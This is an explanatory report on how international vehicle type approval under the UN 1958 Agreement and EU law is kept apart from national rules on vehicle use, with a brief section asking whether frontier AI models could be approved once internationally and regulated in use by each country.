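# Separating international approval of AI products from national rules on their use

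## What does it mean to approve a product but leave its use to each country?

Governments regulate road vehicles with two sets of rules. Technical rules set the standards a car must meet before anyone may sell it, such as those for braking, crash protection and emissions. Traffic rules govern how people may use the car, such as how fast they may drive it, on which roads and with what licence. Many countries write the technical rules together through the United Nations and accept one another's decisions that a vehicle meets them, but they mostly set their own traffic rules.

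The approval layer consists of the shared technical rules and the decision that a product meets them. The use layer consists of the national or local rules on who may use an approved product, and how and where they may use it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013), which covers the approval of mopeds, motorcycles and similar light vehicles, makes this split unusually clear. According to one of its opening paragraphs, the regulation does not affect measures on the use of these vehicles on the road, such as driving-licence requirements, speed limits and access to certain roads.

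### One car, from the laboratory to a road abroad

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a small family car and wants to sell it in the Netherlands and Japan. It takes the design to one national approval authority. The Dutch authority is RDW, which issues about 50,000 approvals a year for whole vehicles and components. An authority can appoint a testing body, called a technical service, to run tests on its behalf, so it may well not test the car itself.

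The tests follow UN Regulations, which are technical rules annexed to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty under which countries adopt common requirements for vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. There were 149 of them by 2019, according to *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019), a guide from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the regional UN body that hosts the work. Some concern avoiding a crash and cover lights, brakes, steering and tyres. Others concern surviving one, including rules on door latches and child restraints, and others limit exhaust gases and noise. Each Regulation includes both requirements and test methods. Under the treaty's current text (United Nations, 2016), drafters must regulate performance rather than design wherever appropriate. For example, a rule on brakes sets how well the car has to stop, and the engineers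 decide how to achieve that.

If the car passes, the authority grants a type approval, which is a public authority's decision, before sale, that a type of product meets set technical requirements. The authority approves the design, so the car a customer buys is not itself crash-tested. The manufacturer then certifies that every car it puts on the market is identical to the approved product. Authorities check that the factory has adequate controls before granting an approval, and they can check again later, according to OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a question-and-answer paper from the international association of carmakers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer also issues a certificate of conformity, which certifies that the finished car matches the approved type.

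Japan is also a party to the 1958 Agreement. If the car is shipped there, Japanese authorities must accept the Dutch approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" wherever Japan applies the same UN Regulation. For a long time, this recognition covered only individual parts, such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. In July 2018, the new UN Regulation No. 0 extended it to the whole vehicle.

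Once the customer drives out of the showroom, very little in the Dutch file affects what happens next. The customer keeps to the left because that is the rule in Japan. The 1949 Geneva *Convention on Road Traffic*, printed by the UK Foreign Office in 1958, requires only that traffic keep to one side throughout a country, and each country picks its side. A later consolidated text of the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* obliges countries to set maximum speeds for all their roads but lets them choose the figures, along with any lower limits for heavy vehicles or new drivers. National law also determines who can get a driving licence, and a city may decide which vehicles can enter its centre.

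A car can also enter a country without being sold there, when its owner drives it across the border. Parties to the 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic* must admit visiting cars that meet its basic technical conditions, and must accept the foreign registration certificate as evidence that a car meets them unless there is evidence to the contrary. The host country can stop treating the car as a visitor after a year, and can apply its own insurance and customs rules throughout. Under the 1949 treaty, each state similarly opened its roads to international traffic while "reserving its jurisdiction over the use of its own roads".

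### Who checks, and who must accept the check

Type approval and self-certification are two ways to hold a carmaker to technical rules, and they differ in when a public official first examines the product. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that its product complies and the authority checks afterwards, for instance by sampling cars already on the market. Recalls are possible under either regime. Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working party on automated vehicles, compared the two at a press briefing by UNECE (2024). By his count, 58 parties had joined the 1958 Agreement by then.

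Mutual recognition is a duty to accept another country's approval without further tests or paperwork. It is separate from how a country approves its own products. A country could run a strict type-approval system and recognise nobody else's results, as plenty of product regulation does. A self-certifying country could also join the 1958 Agreement, as OICA points out, if it accepted approval certificates as proof of compliance. The United States has instead worked through a separate 1998 treaty, whose Global Technical Regulations harmonise requirements but do not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

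The duty in the 1958 Agreement is also limited. It binds only countries that apply the Regulation in question, and each country chooses which ones to apply. A country may keep its own national standard if it accepts the UN approval as an alternative. It must accept the approval only for placing the product on its market. The preamble does refer to products fit "to be used" in other countries, but this means only that the car may be on the road at all. The recognition clause does not restrict the speed limits a country may set.

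### Two forums in Geneva

The two layers have a UN forum each, and UNECE services both.

WP.29 (Working Party 29), officially called the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations since 2000, writes the technical rules. It dates from 1952 and is open to any UN member state, with industry and consumer bodies attending as advisers. Six specialist groups draft the rules on subjects such as lighting, noise and tyres, or crash protection. The rules are openly meant to help trade as well as to protect the public. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the agreements behind WP.29's work as a means to remove technical barriers to trade in motor vehicles.

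WP.1, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, is responsible for the road traffic conventions. It grew out of an ad hoc group on preventing road accidents, which was set up in 1950 and replaced by a permanent working party in 1988 (UNECE, 2017). *Terms of reference and rules of procedure of the Global Forum* (UNECE, 2018), a proposal by Austria, Italy and Japan to revise WP.1's mandate, lists the agreements WP.1 covers: the 1949 and 1968 traffic conventions, the treaties on road signs and markings, and a 1975 agreement on driving permits. WP.1 also issues recommendations on good practice and organises road safety campaigns.

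The forums produce different kinds of rule. A UN Regulation sets a test that a brake, for example, passes or fails. The traffic conventions set an outline that countries fill in, and no laboratory certifies the resulting traffic code. National rules of the road may add provisions to the 1968 convention, but they must match it in substance, so a Belgian in Poland can rely on drivers giving way at roughly the same places as at home.

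Nobody seems to have designed this division from scratch. *The UNECE World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (Erario 2013), a presentation by an Italian transport official who chaired one of WP.29's specialist groups, starts the forum's history with the 1949 traffic convention. On that account, the vehicle rules grew out of the traffic rules and then acquired their own treaty and membership.

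### Why the layers stayed apart

The commercial reason is that a carmaker wants to sell one design in many markets. In *The work of the UNECE World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, a presentation on behalf of the American carmakers' policy body, Heron says that differing national requirements added cost and complexity for manufacturers, and that requirements unique to one market limited what buyers there could choose. OICA makes the same case for recognition, which spares a maker from repeating tests in every country it exports to. At the 2024 briefing, François Guichard of UNECE argued that global rules allow huge economies of scale and lower the price of vehicles. All three sources represent carmakers or work on harmonising car rules, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, because repeating the same test on a brake does not improve it.

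The original preamble appears in *Overeenkomst betreffende het aannemen van eenvormige goedkeuringsvoorwaarden* (1959), published in the Dutch government's treaty series, the Tractatenblad. It covers only equipment and parts, not cars. The signatories wanted conditions that it would "suffice" for a part to fulfil to be approved in their countries, and the current text still uses that word. Meeting the common rule is enough, so a country that has agreed to the rule cannot add requirements of its own.

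Countries' reasons for keeping control over road use are less well documented, perhaps because they seemed too obvious to explain. The 1949 treaty reserves this control in half a sentence and gives no reason, but several can easily be inferred. Safe driving depends on local conditions that are absent from a test track. The 1968 convention requires drivers to adjust their speed to the terrain, the state of the road, the weather and the density of traffic. The cars also differ between countries. Damm put the average age of the fleet at roughly 8 to 10 years in developed countries and 15 to 20 in developing ones. The effect of a speed limit depends largely on how well it is policed, which also varies. And people differ in how much danger they will accept to get somewhere quickly. A government answers to its own voters for that choice, so it would be odd to let a foreign testing body make it.

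Separating a product's approval from the rules on its use assumes that an authority can judge the product's properties apart from its use. For most parts of a car, this is nearly true. A seat belt that holds in a Dutch laboratory will hold in Osaka. But approval does not establish that nobody will get hurt. Damm put the number of people who die on the world's roads at around 1.2 million a year, and listed vehicle technology as one field of work among several, alongside education and infrastructure.

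Even for cars, product approval and rules on use are not completely separate. The 1949 treaty requires a vehicle with a single front lamp to carry it on the side nearest to oncoming traffic, so the side of the road people drive on affects how the vehicle is built. Manufacturers can easily solve this by making left-hand and right-hand versions. Approval and use can be kept separate mainly because cars have drivers. Both traffic conventions require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The approval authority can assess the machine alone because a licensed person, answerable to local police and courts, makes the judgements about how to drive it.

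When a vehicle has no driver, the approval authority also has to examine how the vehicle makes driving decisions. WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It had been discussing coordination with WP.1 on the subject since at least 2023, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Structuring of activities for coordination between WP.1 and WP.29* (2023).

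### The same idea for AI models

The leading AI companies, too, sell software that exercises judgement. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as newer models surpass it. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write a computer program or teach a student algebra without being built specifically for any of those tasks.

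The developer is the organisation that made the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital that has it summarise patients' notes or a bank that has it answer customers. A deployer usually adds its own instructions, data and software to the model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

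Some people would copy the vehicle arrangement for frontier AI models, for the same two reasons. They propose testing each model once, having other countries recognise the result, and letting each country decide how the model may be used in schools, policing, medicine and work. Testing for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing. A model that gives that help in Seoul will presumably give it in Lisbon too, so there seems little sense in forty governments running the same test, and many of them could not run it anyway. But countries already differ over how people may mark exams, pick out suspects, advise patients and sift job applications, so the proposal lets each country decide whether a model may do this work, including whether it may advise a patient with no doctor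 present.

Could governments handle frontier models as they handle cars, with one internationally recognised approval for the model and national rules on its use? Unlike a car's headlamp, a frontier model has no specific purpose. An examiner has to say something useful about what the model will do for unknown deployers, with tools and instructions that did not exist at the time of the test. Type approval also relies on each car matching the approved type, whereas developers revise their models and deployers adapt them. Either problem might be manageable, or might make the comparison unworkable.

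## How does one country's vehicle approval come to bind others?

Japan accepts a Dutch certificate for a headlamp because it agreed in advance to treat such certificates as proof of compliance. Under the 1958 Agreement, this promise becomes a duty in stages. The parties write a rule, each decides whether to apply it, and those that do must accept certificates issued under it. A country has a lot of freedom in the early stages but very little at the end, so a government that dislikes a rule has to act before the certificates arrive.

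### How the parties make a rule

The current version of the treaty, Revision 3, has been in force since September 2017. A specialist group of WP.29 drafts a UN Regulation, and a committee of all the parties then votes on it, with one vote per country. At least half the parties must take part, and four-fifths of those present and voting must be in favour. Before Revision 3, according to OICA, two-thirds was enough.

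The UN Secretary-General then sends the text to every party, and the parties have six months to object. The rule stands unless more than one-fifth of them object, so a government that does nothing has consented. Amendments go through a similar six-month wait. When the UN circulated amendments to UN Regulation No. 0 in December 2023, no party objected during that period, according to a notice from the United Nations (2024).

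The treaty's official list, kept by the United Nations, shows 60 parties. Blocking a rule takes objections from more than one-fifth of them, so at least 13. If all 60 voted, 13 votes against would also defeat a rule, because the remaining 47 fall one short of four-fifths. But the quorum is only 30, and at a meeting of 30 countries, 24 can pass a rule for a membership of 60. Countries that stayed away can still object during the six months. WP.29's record of a March 2026 vote lists 62 parties, but blocking a rule would still take 13 objections, because one-fifth of 62 is 12.4.

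The European Union has far more votes than any other party, because it is a party in its own right and casts the votes of its 27 member states. That is more than twice the 13 needed to block a rule, so no rule can pass against the EU's wishes. Japan or the United Kingdom would need a dozen allies to block one. Before each WP.29 meeting, the EU's governments agree a common position in the Council of the EU, according to a 2026 proposal in the Council's register. Much of the bargaining over a UN rule presumably happens in Brussels before anyone votes in Geneva.

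Only the countries that apply a Regulation can vote on amendments to it or object to them. An amendment adopted by four-fifths of the voting countries binds every country that applies the Regulation. A country can decline a new Regulation, but not an amendment to one it already applies. If it is in the minority, it must accept approvals under the new version or stop applying the Regulation. Revision 3 softened this slightly by letting a country go on granting approvals under an older version, but other countries need not accept those approvals once any transition period has ended.

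The process takes months even after the drafting is done. WP.29 adopted several new UN Regulations in March 2026 and expected them to take effect on 20 October, about seven months later, according to *WP.29* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's documents.

### How a country chooses its rules

A country that joins the treaty is bound by every UN Regulation unless it declares that it will not apply some or all of them. Cambodia and Mongolia both joined in 2026. The United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026) records Cambodia's declaration that no Regulation would bind it. Mongolia made no declaration, so 184 Regulations took effect there on 28 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Mongolia*.

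Many others started small. Japan took on five Regulations in 1998, New Zealand 36 in 2001 and Andorra eight in 2023. South Korea, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam all began with none. A country can add a Regulation at any time later, and the Regulation takes effect there on the sixtieth day after it gives notice.

The list of Regulations that Australia applies has changed over time. Australia applied none when it joined in 2000 and now applies 77, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Australia*. In June 2016, a week before the six-month deadline for objecting, it lodged its disagreement with a draft Regulation on how well seat belts and other restraints protect people in a frontal crash. The United Nations recorded the disagreement in *Australia* (2016) and confirmed that the Regulation would not enter into force for Australia even if the others adopted it. They adopted it as UN Regulation No. 137,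 and on 24 December 2024 Australia notified the United Nations that it would apply it too.

On the same day, Australia gave notice that it would stop applying UN Regulation No. 147, which covers the couplings that join agricultural vehicles. The Regulation had been in force since January 2019. The treaty requires a year's notice, so the change took effect on 24 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Australia* (2024). Australia did not have to give a reason, and its notice contains none.

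During the year of notice, a departing country must keep accepting approvals under the Regulation. Any approvals it has granted remain valid, and it must keep supervising the factories that make the approved products. It also loses its vote on later amendments. Leaving is fairly easy for a country that only imports the product, but a country whose own authority has approved a lot of it is left with years of work.

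In GlobalAutoRegs' *Australia position on the notification of disagreement*, Australia pointed out that a country might fully agree with a new Regulation but be unable to apply it by the date set. The only notice available at the time was one of "disagreement", which under the treaty also counts towards the one-fifth that blocks the rule for everybody. Australia wanted a way to tell the others "not to apply at this time". Revision 3 lets a country notify that it agrees with the Regulation but will not begin applying it yet.

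A country cannot apply a Regulation but leave out a paragraph it dislikes. The treaty lets parties choose which Regulations to apply and opt out of binding arbitration, as Malaysia and Thailand have done, but forbids every other reservation. Choosing among whole Regulations is therefore the main lawful way to deviate at the approval layer. The UN publishes each country's choices, so a carmaker can look up which countries must recognise its approvals.

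A country that wants a narrower exception has to persuade the others to write it into the Regulation itself. The United Kingdom did this for motorcycle helmets. When the EU joined the treaty in 1998, it kept the UK out of the helmet rule, UN Regulation No. 22, until the rule was at least as demanding as the British standard, or until July 2000 at the latest. The UK now applies No. 22, but a paragraph in it allows the UK to ban the sale of helmets that don't meet a particular later version, according to a list of British commitments on GlobalAutoRegs.

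### What a country must accept and what it may keep

Article 3 contains the duty of recognition. It rules out further tests and paperwork and, more importantly, treats a product approved by one party as meeting the corresponding national law of every other party that applies the same Regulation. The importing authority therefore has no reason to ask whether an approved headlamp meets its national standard.

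Each country then has to put this into effect domestically. Under the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule) Amendment Instrument 2021 (No.1) Schedule 7* (2021), a part is "taken to comply" with a national design rule if, among other conditions, the rule names a UN Regulation as an alternative standard and a party applying that Regulation has approved the part.

National rules are in general an "alternative" to the UN's. Where a country keeps its own standard, the manufacturer chooses whether to meet that or the UN standard. OICA adds that the country may accept products built to a third standard, such as the American one, or have no requirement. But it may not impose its own standard on a product with a UN approval.

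This freedom is of little use to a government that wants a stricter standard. If it applies the UN rule on door latches but thinks it too lax and writes a tougher national one, any maker with a UN approval can ignore the tougher rule. The stricter the government makes its rule, the fewer makers will choose to follow it. To raise the standard for everyone, the government would have to win a vote in Geneva or stop applying the Regulation. A national rule that is different but no stricter is more useful, because it lets local firms that do not export sell their products without a UN approval.

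A country can also recognize approvals without a duty to do so. Canada, which is not a party, accepts door latches, front fog lamps and some headlamps with UN approvals. It can stop accepting them without giving the other countries a year's notice.

### What the importing country relies on

A country that gives up the right to test an import must rely on someone else's test. The treaty's schedules, which apply to every UN Regulation, describe how that test must be done and what happens afterwards.

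A manufacturer may apply for approval of a given type in only one country. There, technical services run the tests in their own laboratories or supervise them at the manufacturer's site. The approval authority must select for testing the version of the product likely to perform worst. The technical services must be free of any influence that could bias the result, and an assessor must review their competence at least every three years. A manufacturer can act as its own technical service only if it is formally accredited and the particular Regulation permits it.

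The country that appoints a technical service is also responsible for assessing it. Other countries can ask to see the assessment, and the UNECE secretariat publishes a list of the services each country has appointed, but no international body inspects them. A country that accepts a foreign approval therefore trusts the foreign authority as well as the technical service.

In March 2026 the parties tightened the rules for technical services that audit manufacturers' management systems, requiring them to comply with an international standard for auditing bodies. Germany's representative told WP.29 that UN Regulations increasingly require audits of a company's processes as well as tests of its products. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026), 35 of the 62 parties voted, all in favour. The vote had to be unanimous because one vote against, or one objection in the following six months,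 is enough to stop a change to the schedules, whereas a new technical rule needs only a four-fifths majority.

Testing one headlamp is not much use if the factory then makes worse ones. So the authority checks the factory's controls at the outset and agrees a written plan with the manufacturer for repeating tests at set intervals. It then reviews the controls at least once every three years, and more often where the risk is higher. Inspectors may pick samples at random, and if the controls look poor, they send samples to a technical service for physical tests. When the factory is in another country, the authority there can do the checks and report back.

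After a product is approved, the manufacturer must tell the authority that granted the approval about any change to the details on file. If the change is unlikely to make the product noticeably less safe or more polluting, and the product still meets the rule, the authority updates the file. If the change calls for new tests, the authority extends the approval, and a large enough change can require a new approval. The last digits of every approval number count the extensions, so a foreign official can see how many times the approval has been extended.

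Any country applying a Regulation may ask for the information behind an approval, and the authority that granted it must send this promptly. Since Revision 3 the parties have been building a shared database called DETA, which Germany hosts. It stores test reports and notices of approval, refusal and withdrawal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *What is DETA?* (2026). By November 2026 it held about 153,300 approvals, up from about 132,000 in June. All came from 23 authorities, although 41 parties had named a contact person, according to the November report on GlobalAutoRegs. Some parties may not be uploading their approvals, and others may grant few or none. The treaty obliges a technically competent country to grant approvals to those who qualify, but OICA wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever enforced this. Austria told WP.29 in 2025 that some database entries were incomplete, according to a session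 report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Authorities sometimes have to consult one another before granting an approval. If an application depends on a significant question about what a Regulation means, the authority must tell the others its proposed answer and give them 14 days to reply. Guidance on UN Regulation No. 155, which covers cyber security, applies a similar 14-day period to a manufacturer's first approval. Other countries can comment on the authority's assessment methods during that period, but they cannot veto the approval.

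The importing country can read the evidence but cannot demand more before the product goes on sale. If the product later turns out not to match its approval, the country can act against it under a separate procedure.

### New technology that the rules do not fit

Regulations often assume a particular technology, even when their drafters try to avoid it. For example, a rule on mirrors may assume that drivers look into glass. A system that uses a camera and a screen instead could fail the rule even if it is just as safe. Article 12(6) and Schedule 7 of the treaty provide a way round this.

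The manufacturer applies to one country, which may grant a provisional approval for its own territory. Other countries may accept that approval but do not have to. The first country then sends the committee a file explaining why the technology cannot meet the rule, with test results showing that it is at least as safe and as clean as the rule requires. The committee considers the file at its next session if it arrived at least three months earlier. Four-fifths of the countries that apply the rule and are present and voting must agree. All the countries that apply the rule then have one month to object, and more than one-fifth of them can block the decision. If 40 countries applied the mirror rule, nine objections would block the decision.

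If the exemption stands, every country applying the Regulation must accept it, except those that have given notice that they disagree or wish to wait. A government can therefore refuse one foreign approval of this kind and still apply the Regulation, which it cannot do with an ordinary approval.

The exemption is meant to be temporary. The committee may attach restrictions and a time limit, which must be at least three years. The country that requested the exemption must propose a matching amendment to the Regulation by the specialist group's next session. If it doesn't, it must withdraw the exemption. Other countries therefore get a say in the general rule soon after the first product reaches the market. If the committee refuses the exemption, the treaty allows but does not require the first country to cancel its provisional approval. The EU has a comparable procedure in Article 39 of its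 vehicle approval law.

### Three other ways to share approvals

In the basic arrangement, each Regulation has its own approval, and countries choose which Regulations to apply. UN Regulation No. 0, the 1998 Agreement and EU law each change part of this arrangement.

| Arrangement | How members adopt a rule | May a member decline it? | Must a member accept foreign approvals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 Agreement, ordinary UN Regulation | Four-fifths vote, then six months for objections | Yes | Yes, if it applies the Regulation |
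| UN Regulation No. 0 | Same procedure | Yes, but only the whole package | Yes, for universal approvals |
| 1998 Agreement | Consensus | Yes, through its own law-making | No |
| EU vehicle approval law | EU legislation | No | Yes |

Selective application is awkward for anyone selling complete cars, because a car needs dozens of separate approvals and each importing country may recognise a different list of Regulations. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 0* (2021) bundles these approvals into one. It covers only passenger cars and lists 57 requirements, from door latches and horns to protection in a side impact with a pole. The authority that grants the bundle checks that the certificates cover the car and inspects sample vehicles to see that the manufacturer has built them as described. It does not repeat the tests, and it does not need the expertise to grant each separate approval itself.

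Countries can choose whether to apply No. 0, but one that does must accept a "universal" approval, which covers every applicable requirement on the list, as proof of compliance with all of them, even those in Regulations it has chosen not to apply. It may still refuse to extend the same treatment to spare parts, and it can decide whether to accept "limited" approvals, which omit some requirements or rely on older versions.

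The bundle does not cover everything that governments regulate, and countries may still apply their own requirements to anything outside it. The 2021 list, for example, contains no limits on exhaust gases. The forum updates the list every year, but carmakers were still not satisfied in June 2026. *Expectations for IWVTA from Industry*, a workshop presentation that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, credited the scheme with saving tests and paperwork but described it as not yet global, too narrow and unevenly accepted.

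The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 Agreement. Both are parties to the 1998 Agreement, under which the committee adopts Global Technical Regulations by consensus. A single party can therefore block a rule, whereas under the 1958 Agreement it would need the support of others. The 1998 Agreement does not require parties to recognize each other's approvals. Instead, each party takes an adopted rule through its own law-making process and must report on its progress. The committee seems to have trouble getting these reports, since it has had to repeat its request for them, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs.

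In June 2026, the committee for the 1958 treaty adopted a UN Regulation on automated driving, and the committee for the 1998 treaty established a Global Technical Regulation on the same subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries that apply the UN Regulation will have to accept one another's approvals under it. An American regulator can base its own rule on the global one, but a German approval will have no legal force in the United States.

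EU law goes furthest in making one country's approval binding on others. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, a manufacturer must have a whole-vehicle approval before selling an ordinary new car, and an approval from any member state is valid in all of them. Member states cannot choose which parts of the system to apply. The European Commission can also test vehicles and fine manufacturers, which no UN body can do.

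The UN and EU approval systems overlap. When the EU joined the 1958 Agreement, it accepted UN requirements as alternatives to its own technical rules and warned that it might withdraw from any Regulation that diverged from them. According to a March 2026 decision of the Council of the EU, the UN Regulations that the EU applies are now binding on it and influence its approval law. Member states apply these Regulations as members of the EU, whatever they declared when they joined the Agreement. Ireland applies them even though it never joined. The UN still lists Belgium's old declaration that none of the Regulations binds it, but the declaration makes little practical difference for those that the EU applies.

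EU countries can probably manage without an opt-out because they share a legislature that writes the rules and a court that enforces them. The parties to the 1958 Agreement share neither, so the right to decline a Regulation, or to leave it on a year's notice, makes it much less risky for them to promise to accept other countries' certificates.

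## What may a country still forbid once a vehicle is approved?

Within the European Union, a government that restricts the use of an approved vehicle may have to defend the restriction in court. The EU treaty forbids import quotas between member states and national measures that hinder trade in a similar way. A government can justify such a measure by a public interest such as road safety, health or the environment, but the measure must be proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary. Once a vehicle meets the EU's technical requirements, vehicle approval law also bars member states from keeping it off the market for reasons that those requirements already cover.

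The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied these limits to steering wheels, polluting cars, motorcycle trailers, jet skis and lorries. Its judgments bind only EU countries, but they are probably the most detailed guide to separating approval from rules on use.

### Moving the steering wheel

Poland and Lithuania drive on the right, and most cars there have the steering wheel on the left. Both countries used to refuse to register a right-hand-drive car, such as one from Britain or Ireland, until the owner had the steering wheel moved. The rule covered new cars as well as cars already registered in another EU member state. The European Commission sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against both countries in March 2014.

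The governments cited road safety, which was a reasonable worry because a driver who sits next to the kerb has a poorer view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. But EU approval law already covered the steering equipment of new cars. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) explained in a press summary of the two judgments that a member state could not refuse to register a new car because of steering equipment that met the EU requirements.

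For used cars, the court applied the treaty and held that making owners move the steering wheel went beyond what road safety required. Twenty-two member states already registered or tolerated right-hand-drive cars, and a British tourist could drive one through Poland without modifying it.

The rule in the Court of Justice's *Commission v Poland* (2014) was a condition of registration, so it was formally closer to the approval layer than a speed limit is. It regulated the vehicle rather than its use, because owners had to change the car to comply, whereas they can obey a speed limit by driving differently.

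### Can a city ban a car that the EU has approved?

In 2016 Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court over cars they wanted to keep off their streets. After the diesel cheating scandal, the European Commission had introduced an emissions test on real roads and had to set limits for it. Under the Euro 6 standard, EU legislation limited diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The Commission multiplied this limit by a factor that, as the legal scholar Tati explains, was meant to correct for measurement errors in the new test. A new diesel model could therefore win approval while emitting up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road at first, and up to 120 later.

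The cities asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the new limits. A city can challenge an EU act of this kind only if the act is of "direct concern" to it, which means the act must directly change the city's legal position and leave no discretion to those who carry it out. The cities argued that the new limits took away one of their powers, citing Article 4(3) of Directive 2007/46, the vehicle approval law at the time.

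That article barred member states from using a vehicle's construction or functioning as grounds to restrict its registration, sale, entry into service or "circulation on the road" if it met the directive's requirements. If "circulation on the road" meant driving, Paris could not ban a new diesel that emitted 160 milligrams, because that car now met the requirements.

The General Court read the words this way in December 2018. It held that the limits directly affected the cities' power to regulate traffic, and so it agreed to hear the case. It then ruled for the cities, finding that the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits, and annulled part of the regulation (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The environmental law group ClientEarth welcomed the judgment in *Cities as the new environmental watchdog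 in the EU?* (2019).

The cities had won, but on a reading that left them with less control over their streets. A city could still close a road to all traffic, since that has nothing to do with how a car is built, but it could not close the road only to dirtier cars that had a valid approval. This would have put most low-emission zones in doubt, because they admit vehicles according to how much they pollute, and cities usually judge this by the Euro standard to which the vehicle was approved.

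Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) gives the reasons, starting with the wording. "Circulation on the road" appears in a list with registration, sale and entry into service, and restrictions of that sort create a general barrier to the vehicle market. The court therefore read the phrase as being about getting vehicles onto the market.

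The structure of the article supported this. Its first paragraph required member states to allow the registration, sale and entry into service of compliant vehicles, and did not mention circulation. Its second paragraph set out what they must not obstruct. The court reasoned that, because the two paragraphs complement each other, the ban on obstruction could not be wider than the duty to allow. It added that the directive's obligations concerned placing vehicles on the market and "not their subsequent use".

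The court also considered the directive's purpose and drafting history. The directive set up a single approval procedure for new vehicles, with common construction rules, so that manufacturers could sell them throughout the EU. According to the drafting history, legislators had added "circulation on the road" only to stop member states from evading their duty to let compliant vehicles onto the market. Without those words, a government could register a car and then forbid anyone to drive it.

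Taken alone, the disputed phrase favours the General Court, since most people would say that a car which may not enter Paris is restricted in its circulation. But the General Court's reading turned a law on how to build cars into a law on city traffic, although nothing in the drafting history suggested that aim. The Court of Justice also gave the phrase a function, which answers the complaint that it had ignored those words.

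The cities then lost their case because the limits did not take away the power they were suing to protect, which was the power to ban polluting cars. The limits therefore did not directly concern the cities, and the court dismissed their actions as inadmissible. It did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to relax the Euro 6 limits, so the limits stood as the Commission had set them. The carmakers' association ACEA had intervened in the appeal, and its lawyers, Van Bael & Bellis (2022), reported the result as a success.

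The judgment is useful to city governments because it addresses their fear that the Commission might sue their countries over local bans. The court replied that legislation limiting the local circulation of certain vehicles to protect the environment was not liable to infringe the prohibition. The Climate Litigation Database's *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission* summarises this as clarifying that low-emission zones do not violate the EU framework for emissions testing.

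A city can therefore exclude cars from a low-emission zone without contradicting their approval. The approval also helps the city, which can sort vehicles by Euro standard without testing them.

### Products that nobody may use

The Paris judgment settled how far the approval directive reaches, but a local ban must also respect the treaty's rules on trade. The leading case on this concerns Italy's highway code, which let cars, trolleybuses and certain tractors tow trailers but barred motorcycles from doing so. After a complaint to the Commission, Italy promised in June 2003 to change the rule. It never did, so the Commission sued.

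In the Court of Justice's *Commission v Italy* (2009), Italy's defence came close to separating approval from rules on use. Italy argued that it had not refused to register or admit anybody's trailer, and that the Commission was confusing the conditions for driving a vehicle in Italy with the conditions for selling it there. The court took the argument seriously enough to reopen the case before a larger panel of judges. It invited all the member states to comment on when a rule about the use of goods, rather than their characteristics, counts as a trade barrier.

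Eight governments besides Italy's replied. Denmark, Germany, Greece, France, Cyprus and Sweden wanted the court to treat rules on using products like rules on how shops may sell them. The court already allowed those selling rules if they affected domestic and imported products equally. The six governments accepted an exception for rules that left a product with little or no permitted use. Kokott's (2006) opinion advising the court in a jet ski case, *Åklagaren v Percy Mickelsson and Joakim Roos*, had proposed much the same.

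The Commission preferred to treat total or near-total bans as barriers by definition and to judge milder rules case by case. The Czech government warned against rigid categories, and Denmark pointed out that it would be hard to say when a restriction became severe enough to keep a product off the market.

The court did not adopt the exemption for use rules. It reasoned that people who know they may not tow a trailer with their motorcycle have "practically no interest" in buying one designed for that purpose. By removing demand, the ban kept these trailers out of Italy, even though it applied equally to Italian and foreign ones. The court therefore classed the ban as a trade barrier that needed a justification.

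This applied only to trailers made specially for motorcycles. A car can also tow an ordinary trailer, and the Commission had not shown that the ban kept ordinary trailers out of the Italian market, so its claim about those trailers failed.

Italy also won on the special trailers. It argued that towing one could make a motorcycle unstable and affect its braking, and that neither the EU nor Italy had approval rules to ensure that the combination was safe. The Commission did not dispute the danger. The court held that, without full EU harmonisation, each country may decide how much road safety it wants, and that a stricter rule is not disproportionate just because another country has a laxer one.

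Italy also did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work. The court accepted that governments may choose simple, general rules that drivers can understand and the police can easily enforce.

The court was lenient with Italy. Italy had told the court that it let motorcycles registered in other member states tow trailers on its roads, because it treated them as international traffic under the 1968 traffic convention. Where a motorcycle is registered does not affect how stable its trailer is, but the court's findings do not discuss this.

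Five years later Poland's safety argument failed, partly because so many other countries managed with right-hand-drive cars. The outcomes probably differed because EU approval rules already covered a car's steering, whereas nobody had set safety requirements for a motorcycle with a trailer. A country has more freedom to ban a use when the technical rules have not dealt with its dangers. Even so, Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU 'consolidates' market access test in the enforcement of Art 34 TFEU*, argues that the right-hand-drive judgments confirmed the trailer case's approach of testing whether a national rule hinders a product's access to the market.

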